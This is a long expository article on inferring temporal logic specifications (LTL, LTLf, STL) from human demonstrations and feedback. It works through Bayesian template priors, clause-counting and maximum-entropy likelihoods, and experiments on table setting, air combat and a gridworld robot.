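# Inferring temporal logic specifications from human demonstrations and feedback

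## Temporal logic, traces and the inference problem

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how events must unfold over time, including what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must wait for something else. Engineers use it to specify the behaviour of programs, circuits and robots because a computer can automatically check a recorded run against a formula. Writing the formulas takes training, and even trained people get them wrong. Specification inference is the attempt to obtain the formula from evidence that almost anyone can supply, such as a demonstration of the task, a verdict on an attempt, a correction, or a judgement that one attempt was better than another.

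### A task in which order matters

A cook making a salad should wash their hands before touching the food. The goals "clean hands" and "finished salad" don't capture this rule, because a cook who makes the salad with dirty hands and washes afterwards achieves both. A photograph of the kitchen at the end would show clean hands and a full bowl whether the cook washed before or after, so detecting the mistake requires a record of what the cook did along the way.

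Temporal logic starts from atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts about a moment. Two are enough for the salad: *clean* (the cook's hands are clean) and *salad* (the salad is made). A labelling function connects these facts to the physical world. It takes a raw state, such as a camera image or a robot's position, and returns the set of propositions true in that state. Applying it moment by moment turns a recording into a trace, a sequence of such sets. Here are two traces of three moments each, numbered 0, 1 and 2:

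- Wash-first: { }, {clean}, {clean, salad}
- Wash-last: { }, {salad}, {clean, salad}

The wash-first and wash-last traces begin and end the same way. A specification is the set of acceptable traces, and for this task it must include wash-first and exclude wash-last.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sets of traces with a small grammar. Every atomic proposition p is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), X φ (next) and φ U ψ (until). The original logic deals with infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the version for traces that stop, LTLf, which suits demonstrations because demonstrations stop. Its rules fix when a formula holds at position i of a trace whose final position is *last*:

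- p holds at i if p is in the set at position i.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not.
- φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both parts do.
- X φ holds at i if i < last and φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ last, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

F φ (eventually) is short for true U φ, and G φ (always) is short for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

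In the wash-first trace, F salad is true because *salad* holds at position 2. G clean is false because *clean* fails at position 0, although it would be true from position 1 onwards. X clean is true because position 1 exists and contains *clean*. At position 2, X clean would be false because there is no next position. ¬salad U clean is true because *clean* first holds at position 1 and *salad* is absent at position 0, the only earlier position.

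The formula ¬salad U clean is false on the wash-last trace because *salad* appears at position 1 and *clean* first appears at position 2. The whole task is (¬salad U clean) ∧ F salad, which means that there is no salad until the hands are clean and that there is eventually a salad.

The formal "until" differs from the everyday word in two ways that matter when a program has to guess formulas. First, it requires that the awaited event happen. A cook who does nothing for three moments violates ¬salad U clean, even though the cook never touched food with dirty hands. Second, it allows salad and clean to become true at the same moment, so a trace that goes from { } straight to {clean, salad} satisfies the formula.

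Operators can nest. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses the example of a delivery robot with the rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), where → means "if … then". After every pickup there must be a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. The trace {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies this rule, but {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies only the looser rule G(pickup → F deliver).

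Some formulas change meaning when traces are finite. Over an infinite trace, G F kitchen requires a robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever, and F G kitchen requires it to eventually stay there forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, both require only that the robot be in the kitchen at the last moment. A conditional rule such as G(request → F response) still requires a response at the same time as each request or later. LTLf also cannot express some properties that regular expressions can. For example, no LTLf formula picks out exactly the traces of even length.

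### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Many requirements concern quantities, such as how close a robot comes to a person or how soon a voltage settles. Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for such requirements in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004). STL formulas are built from numerical conditions of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the signal. The temporal operators carry time intervals, so F with the subscript [0,10] means "at some time within the next 10 seconds". In a later paper, they give an example from circuit simulation in which the size of a signal must always stay below 6 and, whenever a trigger rises, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

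STL formulas can also be scored by robustness, a number that is positive when a signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it, and whose size measures by how much. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) give the rules for computing it in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. The robustness of a condition μ(x) ≥ 0 at time t is μ(x(t)). Negation flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. G takes the minimum over its time interval, and F takes the maximum. For "φ until ψ", each time at which ψ might hold gets a value, which is the smaller of ψ's robustness at that time and φ's lowest robustness up to then. The formula's robustness is the largest of these values.

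Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 m from a person, and its distance d, measured once a second, is 3.0, 1.8, 1.3 and 2.2 m. The requirement is that d − 1 ≥ 0 at every reading, and the values of d − 1 are 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2. The "always" operator, G, takes the minimum of these values, so the robustness is 0.3, meaning the robot complied with 30 cm to spare. If the third reading had been 0.6 m, the robustness would have been −0.4.

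Suppose a second requirement is "at some point come within 1.5 m". Its values on the original signal are −1.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.7, and F takes the maximum, 0.2. The two requirements together have robustness 0.2, the smaller of 0.3 and 0.2. No signal could have robustness above 0.25 on the pair, because the closest distance must fall within a band half a metre wide.

*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler) gives an algorithm that computes the robustness value in time linear in the size of the signal. The value is a coarse measure, though, because the minimum depends only on the worst moment. A robot that strays to 0.6 m for one second gets the same score as one that stays there for an hour. When a formula combines distances and speeds, the choice of units also affects which condition determines the score.

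### The inference problem

Inference starts from traces and seeks a formula that explains them. The learner receives a set of atomic propositions, a labelling function, some traces and a concept class, which is the set of formulas it may consider. The traces may be labelled acceptable or unacceptable, or they may be unlabelled demonstrations that are presumed to be good. The learner must return either a formula from the class or a probability for each formula in it.

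LTL has infinitely many formulas, so the concept class has to be limited. Roy and Huang bound a formula's size (the number of nodes in its syntax tree) and its temporal depth (how deeply its temporal operators are nested). On their count, G(p → F ¬q) has size 5 and depth 2. Other methods allow only formulas of certain shapes, as with the template priors used for setting a dinner table.

With labels, the basic test is consistency. A formula is consistent with a set of labelled traces if it accepts every trace labelled acceptable and rejects every trace labelled unacceptable. The version space is the set of all formulas in the concept class that pass this test. A toy class of four formulas for the salad shows how it shrinks:

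- F salad
- F clean ∧ F salad
- X clean
- (¬salad U clean) ∧ F salad

A person labels the wash-first trace acceptable. All four formulas accept it, so the version space is still the whole class. The person then labels the wash-last trace unacceptable, which eliminates F salad and F clean ∧ F salad because both accept it. X clean survives, although it is an unreasonable rule that requires clean hands at exactly the next moment. The person then accepts a slower cook's trace, { }, { }, {clean}, {clean, salad}. X clean rejects this trace, so only the intended formula remains.

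In practice, a class can contain millions of formulas, and the labels rarely narrow them to one. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys methods for choosing among the formulas consistent with the labels, usually by looking for the smallest.

The Bayesian approach keeps many formulas in play and attaches a degree of belief to each. The prior P(φ) is the belief in formula φ before any data. The likelihood P(D | φ) is the probability of seeing the data D if φ were the task. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the belief after the data:

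P(φ | D) = P(φ) P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) P(D | φ′)

where the sum runs over every formula φ′ in the class. The formula with the highest posterior is the maximum a posteriori formula, or MAP formula.

Suppose a learner considers two formulas for the salad task. One leaves the order free and has a prior of 0.8. The other requires the cook to wash first and has a prior of 0.2. The learner also assumes that a cook who is free to choose would wash first half the time. After one wash-first demonstration, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the free-order formula and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the wash-first formula. The wash-first formula then has a posterior of one third, so the free-order formula is still the MAP formula. After a second such demonstration, the two formulas tie at 0.2. After a third, the products are 0.1 and 0.2, and the wash-first formula becomes the MAP formula with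 a posterior of two thirds.

This result depends almost entirely on the "half the time" assumption. If cooks wash first out of habit whether or not it is required, the likelihoods are equal and even a hundred demonstrations would leave the prior unchanged. A Bayesian learner therefore needs a model of the demonstrator as well as the task. In return, it can tolerate mistakes. A version space permanently discards the right formula after a single wrong label, whereas a Bayesian learner that assigns the label a small but nonzero likelihood under that formula can recover the formula with later evidence.

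This literature often refers to Markov decision processes (MDPs) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An MDP models step-by-step choice using states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and usually a numerical reward. IRL infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour observed in an MDP.

### From program verification to human demonstrations

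Temporal logic entered computing as a tool for proving programs correct. The usual account of correctness in the 1970s concerned programs that compute an answer and halt. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) observed that this account ignored operating systems, for which halting is abnormal, and adapted an existing tense logic to reason about them. His two central notions were invariance, a property that holds throughout a run, and eventuality, a guarantee that one situation will follow another, such as a系统 granting every request at some point. In today's notation these are G φ and G(φ → F ψ). The framework covered any system that changes in discrete steps, and Pnueli mentioned robot-driving programs in passing.

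Two decades later, the difficulty of writing specifications in temporal logic was a bigger obstacle than the logic itself. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, gave the example of an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of its doors there. This requirement is easy to state in English, but the LTL version uses nested "untils" that few people could write correctly. Dwyer and colleagues proposed a catalogue of ready-made patterns, then collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to test its coverage in practice. The catalogue covered 511 of them, or 92%.

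| Pattern | Meaning | LTL form over a whole run | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Whenever P happens, Q follows | G(P → F Q) | 245 |
| Universality | P holds throughout | G P | 119 |
| Absence | P never happens | G ¬P | 85 |
| Existence | P happens at some point | F P | 26 |
| Precedence | P happens only after S | F P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P)) | 26 |
| Chains and counted occurrences | Ordered sequences; P a set number of times | varies | 10 |
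| No match | | | 44 |

Each pattern also has a scope, such as "after Q" or "between Q and R", but 80% of the specifications applied to the whole run. The precedence form is a stricter version of the salad formula. A cook who never makes a salad satisfies it, but washing and salad cannot happen at the same time.

The survey suggests, but does not establish, that a small concept class may be enough for inference. Dwyer and colleagues sorted the specifications by hand, and 304 of the 555 came from them, their collaborators or their students, although response, universality and absence were also the most common patterns among the rest. The specifications concerned protocols, control systems and databases, so applying the result to household chores is an extrapolation. About ten of the specifications were plainly wrong because the formula did not match its English description or made no sense.

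Writing specifications is error-prone, so in *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus tried extracting them from running software. Their tool recorded how programs call a software library and summarised the frequent patterns as a state machine, for instance that a program opens a network socket before using it and closes it afterwards. They assumed that common behaviour is usually correct, which is reasonable for software that has passed some tests. They also noted a limit that still applies to the field. By an old theorem of E Mark Gold's, correct examples alone do not, in general, determine the rule behind them, because any finite set of examples fits both a broad rule and a narrow one. Later researchers mined LTL formulas instead of state machines. For STL, Neider and Roy report that most methods fill in a formula of fixed structure, and only a handful search among formulas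 of arbitrary structure.

Around 2017, researchers began to infer specifications from agent behaviour and demonstrations as well as from program runs. Kasenberg and Scheutz looked for persistent rules in the optimal behaviour of an agent in an MDP, and Yoo and Belta mined STL formulas from demonstrations. Shah and co-workers introduced a Bayesian method in 2018. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) extended it in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* to learn from unacceptable executions too, starting from the observation that human apprentices can tell whether someone has done a task correctly long before they can do it well themselves. Because a person offers only a few demonstrations, while a program can be run as many times as needed, how often a pattern appears in demonstrations is a much weaker guide to what is correct.

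### Who supplies the propositions

Most of these methods assume that someone has already chosen the atomic propositions and built the labelling function. Shah and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) still starts from a fixed vocabulary and a known labelling function. Exceptions include the work of Yoo and Belta, who infer the numerical conditions along with the formula.

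Much of the difficulty can lie in this step. If *clean* is removed from the salad vocabulary, the wash-first trace becomes { }, { }, {salad} and the wash-last trace becomes { }, {salad}, {salad}. A learner with the two labels can still find a consistent formula, X ¬salad, which forbids the salad from being ready at the second moment but has nothing to do with hygiene. Finding a consistent formula therefore does not show that the vocabulary includes the fact that mattered.

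Whether a recorded behaviour satisfies a formula can also depend on how the recording is converted into a trace. Tumova and colleagues note that some researchers add a new moment only when a proposition changes, while others sample at regular intervals. X means "after the next change" under the first convention and "one sampling interval later" under the second.

Sensor readings can also be wrong. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, observe that earlier work on noisy data mostly allowed for wrong labels but assumed the traces were correct. If a camera reports *salad* a moment too early, that one false reading turns the acceptable trace { }, { }, {clean, salad} into wash-last. Their method groups each recorded trace with all the traces that differ from it in at most k individual facts, then looks for a small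 formula that fits at least one member of each group, with some allowance for wrong labels. For a two-moment trace over two propositions and k = 1, a group has five members. The method needs a value for k in advance, and it can correct misread propositions but cannot supply missing ones.

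## Setting a dinner table with Bayesian inference over formula templates

Setting a dinner table follows a few simple rules. The right pieces must end up in the right places, some must go down before others, and the person's hands must stay clear of the centrepiece throughout. Shah, Kamath and colleagues showed in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) how to infer such rules from recordings of people doing the task, using a method that returns a posterior distribution over formulas. The 2019 extension, published in a journal in 2023, added a test on air-combat training.

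### Three kinds of clause

Every candidate formula uses "and" to join three kinds of clauses. Shah and colleagues chose these kinds from the patterns that Dwyer and colleagues had catalogued.

| Clause | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | G τ | The person's wrists never come too close to the centrepiece |
| Eventual | π → F ω | If the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon is eventually in place |
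| Ordering | π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | If the table needs a large plate, the small plate stays off until the large one is down |

Here τ is a constraint, such as keeping clear of the centrepiece, and ω means that a subtask is complete, such as the fork being in its place. The condition π means that the subtask is needed, and its value stays the same for the whole demonstration. Given a list of candidate constraints and subtasks, the learner only has to infer which constraints to keep, which subtasks to require and which pairs of subtasks to put in order.

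A sequence produces an ordering clause for every pair in it, including non-adjacent pairs. "Large plate, then small plate, then bowl" gives three clauses, although the one putting the large plate before the bowl follows from the other two when all three pieces are needed. Ordering clauses can also make eventual clauses redundant, because "until" requires the awaited event to happen.

### Priors that build formulas at random

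The prior is a short random program that outputs a formula. For the global and eventual clauses, the program goes through the candidates and keeps each one with probability 0.8. For the orderings, Shah and colleagues wrote three alternative programs:

- The single-chain prior shuffles all the subtasks and requires them in exactly that order.
- The chain-set prior shuffles the subtasks into a line and cuts the line after each one with probability 0.3. Order matters within a piece of the line but not between pieces.
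- The forest prior builds trees in which each subtask must precede everything below it. It inserts the subtasks one at a time, in random order. A new subtask starts its own tree with weight 5, or joins an existing tree with weight equal to the number of subtasks already there. If it joins a tree, the same draw repeats among the branches under that tree's root.

The single-chain prior makes every complete order equally likely and gives zero probability to any task that leaves some order free, so the learner cannot infer such a task from any amount of data. The chain-set prior allows free order but makes sequences more likely. With five subtasks, it gives an unbroken chain a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%, and a task with no ordering 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The forest prior adds branching. For example, a tablecloth may have to go down before the plates and the glasses, which can then follow in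 either order.

None of the three can express the rule that two subtasks must both precede a third but may come in either order. For example, a cook may have to wash their hands and rinse the lettuce, in either order, before tossing the salad. In a tree, tossing the salad can sit directly below only one of those steps.

### Turning demonstrations into evidence

The true likelihood of a demonstration depends on how people move and what the surroundings allow. Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid modeling either, so they substituted a complexity-based likelihood, which depends only on the number of clauses in the formula.

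A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of true and false clauses, and only one makes every clause true. If all patterns were equally likely, a random execution would satisfy the formula with probability 1/2^N. A demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore gets a weight of 2^N. If it satisfies two formulas with N₁ and N₂ clauses, the likelihood ratio of the first to the second is 2^(N₁ − N₂), so each demonstration that satisfies both doubles the odds in favor of the longer formula for every extra clause. A demonstration that violates the formula gets a small weight ε, so that a single violation does not rule the formula out.

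The idea comes from the psychology of concept learning. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, showed eight people a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and asked which other numbers would fit. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they overwhelmingly settled on multiples of ten, although the examples were also all multiples of five. Tenenbaum explained this by the size principle. If examples are random draws from a concept, each has probability 1/10 under "multiples of ten" and 1/20 under "multiples of five" for numbers up to 100, so four examples favour the narrower rule by 16 to 1 (2⁴).

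Shah and colleagues also tested a complexity-independent likelihood for comparison, which is 1 − ε for a demonstration that satisfies the formula and ε for one that does not. It corresponds to a model without the size principle that Tenenbaum had tested, which fitted people's judgements less well than the full Bayesian model (R² of 0.74 against 0.91).

Suppose a table needs only a plate and a fork. One candidate formula has a single clause, F plate. Another has three: F plate, F fork and ¬fork U plate. Five people each lay the plate and then the fork, which satisfies both formulas. Under the complexity-based likelihood, each demonstration multiplies the odds for the three-clause formula by 2³/2¹ = 4, so five multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024. If the prior favoured the one-clause formula by 100 to 1, the posterior would favour the three-clause formula by about 10 to 1. Under the complexity-independent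 likelihood, the odds would stay at 100 to 1 for the one-clause formula, however many such demonstrations were added.

The published priors give long formulas much more probability than that. Under the chain-set prior, F plate on its own has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048. The three-clause formula has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.224, where 0.35 is the chance of an uncut line with the plate first. The longer formula is almost 5 times as probable before any demonstration.

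Counting clauses only roughly measures how much a formula rules out. Suppose a person places each of three pieces once, with all orders equally likely. A full chain then permits one order in 6, but its three ordering clauses count as a factor of 8. For eight pieces, the chain permits one order in 40,320, but its 28 clauses count as a factor of about 268 million. Redundant clauses inflate the evidence for long sequences. A conditional clause also adds a factor of 2 when its condition is false, so a dinner without dessert counts in favour of the dessert-spoon rule.

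The 2019 extension applies the same counting to executions that a person has labelled unacceptable. Of the 2^N patterns, 2^N − 1 violate the formula, so a formula that correctly rejects such an execution gets a weight of 2^N / (2^N − 1). This is 2 for one clause, 8/7 for three and almost exactly 1 for a dozen. A formula that wrongly accepts the execution gets a weight of ε. Unacceptable examples therefore affect the inference mainly by penalising formulas that are too loose. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) adapts Bayesian inference to a related problem, finding formulas that describe how two sets of plans differ.

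### Sampling the posterior

The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all formulas the template allows. With one possible global constraint and eight subtasks, there are about 200 million formulas under the chain-set prior and 2.4 billion under the forest prior.

Shah and colleagues avoided computing the sum by using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling. An MCMC sampler holds one formula at a time and proposes a random change to it, such as adding a clause or rearranging the order. It tends to accept changes that raise the posterior and accepts others only occasionally. This decision requires only the ratio of the two formulas' posteriors, in which the sum cancels. Over a long enough run, the share of time the sampler spends at each formula approaches that formula's posterior probability.

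Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, with 100 as a warm-up. On a desktop computer, a run took about 10 minutes with five training demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. They compared their method with TempLogIn, an earlier algorithm by Kong, Jones and Belta that searches systematically through STL formulas. TempLogIn took 33 minutes to find formulas with three clauses, none of which captured the behaviours in the template, and did not finish within 24 hours when allowed five clauses. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because TempLogIn also has to infer the numerical conditions that Shah and colleagues supplied by hand.

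### Simulated missions and a real table

The simulated tests used an agent on a flat map with places to visit and threats to avoid. Shah and colleagues programmed the agent to follow a known formula and measured how closely the inferred formulas matched it. Their score is the number of clauses the two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either.

In the first scenario, the agent visited four places in a fixed order. The complexity-based likelihood recovered more of the true formula than the complexity-independent one, which gave high probability to simple, uninformative formulas. With enough demonstrations, the chain-set prior recovered the exact formula. The forest prior did better with few demonstrations but did not recover the exact formula even with 30.

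Two further scenarios had five places each. When three of the places had a fixed order, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors with ten or more demonstrations. When the order was free, the true formula was the MAP formula with ten or more demonstrations, although the forest prior left more unnecessary orderings in the rest of the posterior.

Shah and colleagues attribute those extra orderings to a bias in the forest prior towards longer chains. But their published procedure and settings imply the reverse, since five subtasks would have an average of about 1.3 ordered pairs under the forest prior and 5.2 under the chain-set prior. More likely, the extra orderings appear because trees can fit more coincidences in the demonstrations. If one place happened to come first in every demonstration, a tree can put it before the other four without ordering those four, which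 a chain cannot do. The likelihood is then multiplied by 2 for each of the four clauses in every demonstration.

Six participants gave 71 demonstrations of setting the real table with eight pieces: two plates, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. The layout depended on the food. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true specification required that the wrists never come too close to the centrepiece, that every piece the meal calls for end up in place, and that the large plate go down first, then the small plate, then the bowl.

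With the chain-set prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the MAP formula contained one extra rule, that the fork must go down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but only four of the 71 demonstrations broke the rule. Some of the other 67 may provide little evidence of anyone's habits, because a demonstration also satisfies the rule if the meal doesn't need both a fork and a spoon.

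The true formula has 12 clauses and the inferred one has 13, so their similarity score is 12/13, or 92%. Shah and colleagues point out that extra orderings do not make a robot behave incorrectly, since a table laid fork first is still properly laid. The error matters more when someone uses the formula to judge other people's work, because it would reject a properly laid table on which the spoon went down first.

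It is not obvious why the extra rule survived four violations. Shah and colleagues say that they set ε so that one violation would cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations, which for this task means a weight of about 2⁻¹⁴⁸ per violation. If the true formula fits all 71 demonstrations, the extra rule gains a factor of 2⁶⁷ from the 67 that comply and loses a factor of about 2⁶⁴⁰ from the four that do not, so it should have been rejected. Perhaps the true formula also failed on those four demonstrations, or the sampler never reached the better formula. The program may also have used the number printed for ε, about 103, as the weight itself. The four violations would then lower the extra rule's score by a factor of only about 2²¹, and it would win easily.

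Whatever the cause, the likelihood treats a shared habit like a requirement. It also assumes the demonstrations are independent, although each participant contributed about twelve on average, so one person's habit can count a dozen times.

### Air-combat exercises

The third test had no known formula. Military pilots train in large-force exercises, which a mission commander reviews afterwards. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 of these exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as commander judged whether each exercise had met each of three objectives, and the learner had to infer a formula for each objective from these verdicts. In each round, it trained on 18 exercises and predicted the verdicts on the other six.

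The method was compared with four recurrent neural networks, which are models designed for sequences. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Losses of at most 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks (all four) | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.481 |
| Bayesian, chain-set prior | 0.674 | 0.712 | 0.877 |
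| Bayesian, forest prior | 0.674 | 0.676 | 0.877 |

All four networks have identical scores because they tended to predict the most common verdict in training, so the Bayesian method beat little more than a constant guess. With only 24 exercises, one verdict changes the scores by several hundredths. When Shah and colleagues trained and tested on all 24 exercises, the chain-set formulas scored 0.959, 0.918 and 0.959, but these scores measure how well the formulas fit the data, not how well they would predict new exercises.

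The formulas are at least readable enough to show where they go wrong. The vocabulary included a proposition for friendly losses staying below 25%, so a single global clause would almost define the third objective. The inferred formula contained that clause, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Both events were common in successful exercises, so the likelihood favored formulas that required them, much as it could with the fork and the spoon.

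### How much the template decides

The template's conditions apply only at the start, so it cannot in general express response rules, G(P → F Q), the most common kind in the survey by Dwyer and colleagues. Inference over this template therefore cannot recover the rule "Whenever a guest's glass is empty, refill it", even if every demonstration follows it.

Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) later tested whether changing the template changes the inferred specification, using spatial rules. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, they asked 35 people to pack coloured objects into a simulated box. Their method infers rules such as "green objects are east of red objects", and their template required every part of a rule to describe the same class of object. Dropping that requirement raised the number of formulas to check from about 49,000 to 470,000 and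 the run time from 4.5 to 61 seconds, but did not change any participant's inferred specification. A stricter template without north–south relations produced different specifications, which overlapped with the originals by 76% on average.

Here the original template mostly saved time. But the test was fairly easy, because participants imitated arrangements that the researchers had generated from twelve rules in the same language. People free to invent their own rules might more often choose ones that don't fit the template.

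Cuellar and colleagues also replaced clause counting with an estimate of how often each rule held by accident, which they obtained by scattering the objects at random 100 times. They kept a rule only if the chance that every demonstration would satisfy it by accident was below 5%. Each demonstration therefore gives little support to a rule that random placement usually satisfies, whereas clause counting would give it a factor of 2 per demonstration. Random placement does not reproduce human habits, though, so this correction would probably not remove a rule like fork before spoon. For behaviour over time, the equivalent is a likelihood that models the environment.

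### Priors based on length, and priors from language models

Many other methods are biased toward short formulas. A simple prior of this kind halves a formula's probability for each node in its syntax tree. In the plate-and-fork example, F plate has two nodes and the three-clause formula has ten, so the prior odds are 2⁸, or 256 to 1, in favour of F plate. Under the complexity-based likelihood, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the longer formula by 4. The two formulas are equally probable after four demonstrations, and the longer one is four times as probable after five.

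Without the size principle, a preference for short formulas fails when all the examples are good ones. As Neider and Roy point out, the shortest formula consistent with any set of acceptable traces is "true", which accepts everything. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) instead limits the formula's size and looks for a formula that fits the traces when no stricter one within the limit does. This resembles a model Tenenbaum tested, which always picks the most specific rule that fits. That model matched people well when one rule was much narrower than its rivals, but was too conservative otherwise because it ignored every other plausible rule.

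A preference for short formulas can also drop real requirements. *PriTL*, the tool in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), was tested on the task F(a ∧ F b), which means "a eventually happens, with b at the same time or later". From a sample of 10, it inferred only that b eventually happens with probability above 0.97. With larger samples, it also inferred that a eventually happens, but it still missed the order. The clause-counting likelihood tends to make the opposite mistake of adding orderings that nobody required.

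Prior knowledge can also describe behaviour rather than formulas. In *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018) start from a probability distribution over trajectories and look for formulas that are informative relative to it. If that distribution already included the habit of laying forks first, the fork-before-spoon rule would add little information. But whoever specified the distribution would need to know about the habit already, and could not learn it from six participants demonstrating a single task.

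Language models could provide such background knowledge, since they learn from a great deal of text about how people do things. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) used them as priors over Python programs. They gave a model a few inputs and outputs of a hidden function, sampled programs from it, and grouped those that behaved alike on a set of test inputs. The algorithm then requested the outputs that would best separate the groups and stopped when one group held more than half the probability.

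They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 1,114 functions. In most settings, the method was more accurate, by up to 22 percentage points, than letting the same model choose its own questions and decide when to stop. But the priors were overconfident for every model, and the most probable group contained the right program far less often than its probability implied. The search could end early when a wrong group had too much prior weight.

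Nobody appears to have published a comparable prior over temporal logic formulas. Such a prior could supply the everyday knowledge that tablecloths go under plates. It could also give high probability to placing the fork before the spoon, because people usually describe setting a table in that order.

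## A gridworld robot that must dry off before recharging

Counting clauses only crudely measures how strongly a demonstration supports a formula. A demonstration that satisfies a formula is stronger evidence for it if random behaviour would rarely satisfy it. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) builds a likelihood on this idea and tests it on a simulated robot that moves around a small grid of coloured tiles.

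Red tiles are lava, yellow tiles are recharging points, blue tiles are water and brown tiles are for drying off. The robot must reach a yellow tile and never touch a red one. If it steps in water, it must dry off on a brown tile before recharging. The dinner-table template cannot express this rule because its conditions stay fixed throughout a demonstration, while the robot can get wet partway through and more than once.

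### Formulas that look backwards

The formulas for this task use past-time operators, which refer to what has already happened:

- H a (historically) holds at position i if a holds at every position up to and including i.
- P a (once) holds at i if a holds at some position up to and including i.
- a S b (since) holds at i if b holds at some position j ≤ i and a holds at every position after j, up to and including i.

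They mirror G, F and U, except that a trace satisfies a past-time formula if the formula holds at the last position. H ¬red at the end of a trace means the same as G ¬red at the start. The drying rule is

H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

Whenever the robot is on a yellow tile, it must have dried off since it was last in water, if it has been in water at all. The trace {blue}, {brown}, {yellow} satisfies the rule. The traces {brown}, {blue}, {yellow} and {blue}, {brown}, {blue}, {yellow} violate it, because in both the robot recharges without drying off after its last time in water. A robot that falls in the water and never dries off or recharges also satisfies the rule. That robot would violate the future-time formula G(blue → (¬yellow U brown)), because "until" requires it to dry off eventually.

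### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

For each candidate formula φ, the likelihood uses p, how often the demonstrator satisfies φ, and q, how often a robot choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy φ in the same environment.

Many distributions over traces have a success rate of p. The principle of maximum entropy picks the one that assumes the least beyond that rate. If r(ξ) is the probability that random actions produce the trace ξ, this distribution is

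P(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z

where φ(ξ) is 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, and λ and Z are constants that make the success rate equal p and the probabilities add up to 1.

Because φ(ξ) has only two values, the constants are easy to find. Under random actions, the satisfying traces have a total probability of q. The formula above multiplies each of them by e^λ/Z, and their new total must be p, so e^λ/Z = p/q. The violating traces start with a total of 1 − q and must end with 1 − p, so 1/Z = (1 − p)/(1 − q). This gives

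- P(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ
- P(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not

For n independent demonstrations, of which k satisfy φ, the likelihood is the product of the r(ξ) terms times

(p/q)^k · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n − k)

The r(ξ) terms are the same for every formula, so they cancel when the learner compares two formulas. The learner doesn't know p, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues substitute the observed share k/n. The logarithm of the remaining factor is then n times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between success rates p and q, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

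n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

This score gives a formula and its negation the same value, so "always avoid lava" would tie with "touch lava at some point". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assign zero prior probability to any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance, and equal prior probability to all the others.

Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two formulas. Random actions would satisfy the first 5% of the time and the second 50% of the time. With p = 1, the first formula gets a factor of (1/0.05)⁵ = 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and the second gets 2⁵ = 32, so the first is better supported by 10⁵ to 1. If one of the five demonstrations violated the first formula, p would be 0.8 and its factor would be 16⁴ × (0.2/0.95), or about 13,800. That is still about 430 times the second formula's factor, so a single mistake by the demonstrator need not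 rule out the correct formula.

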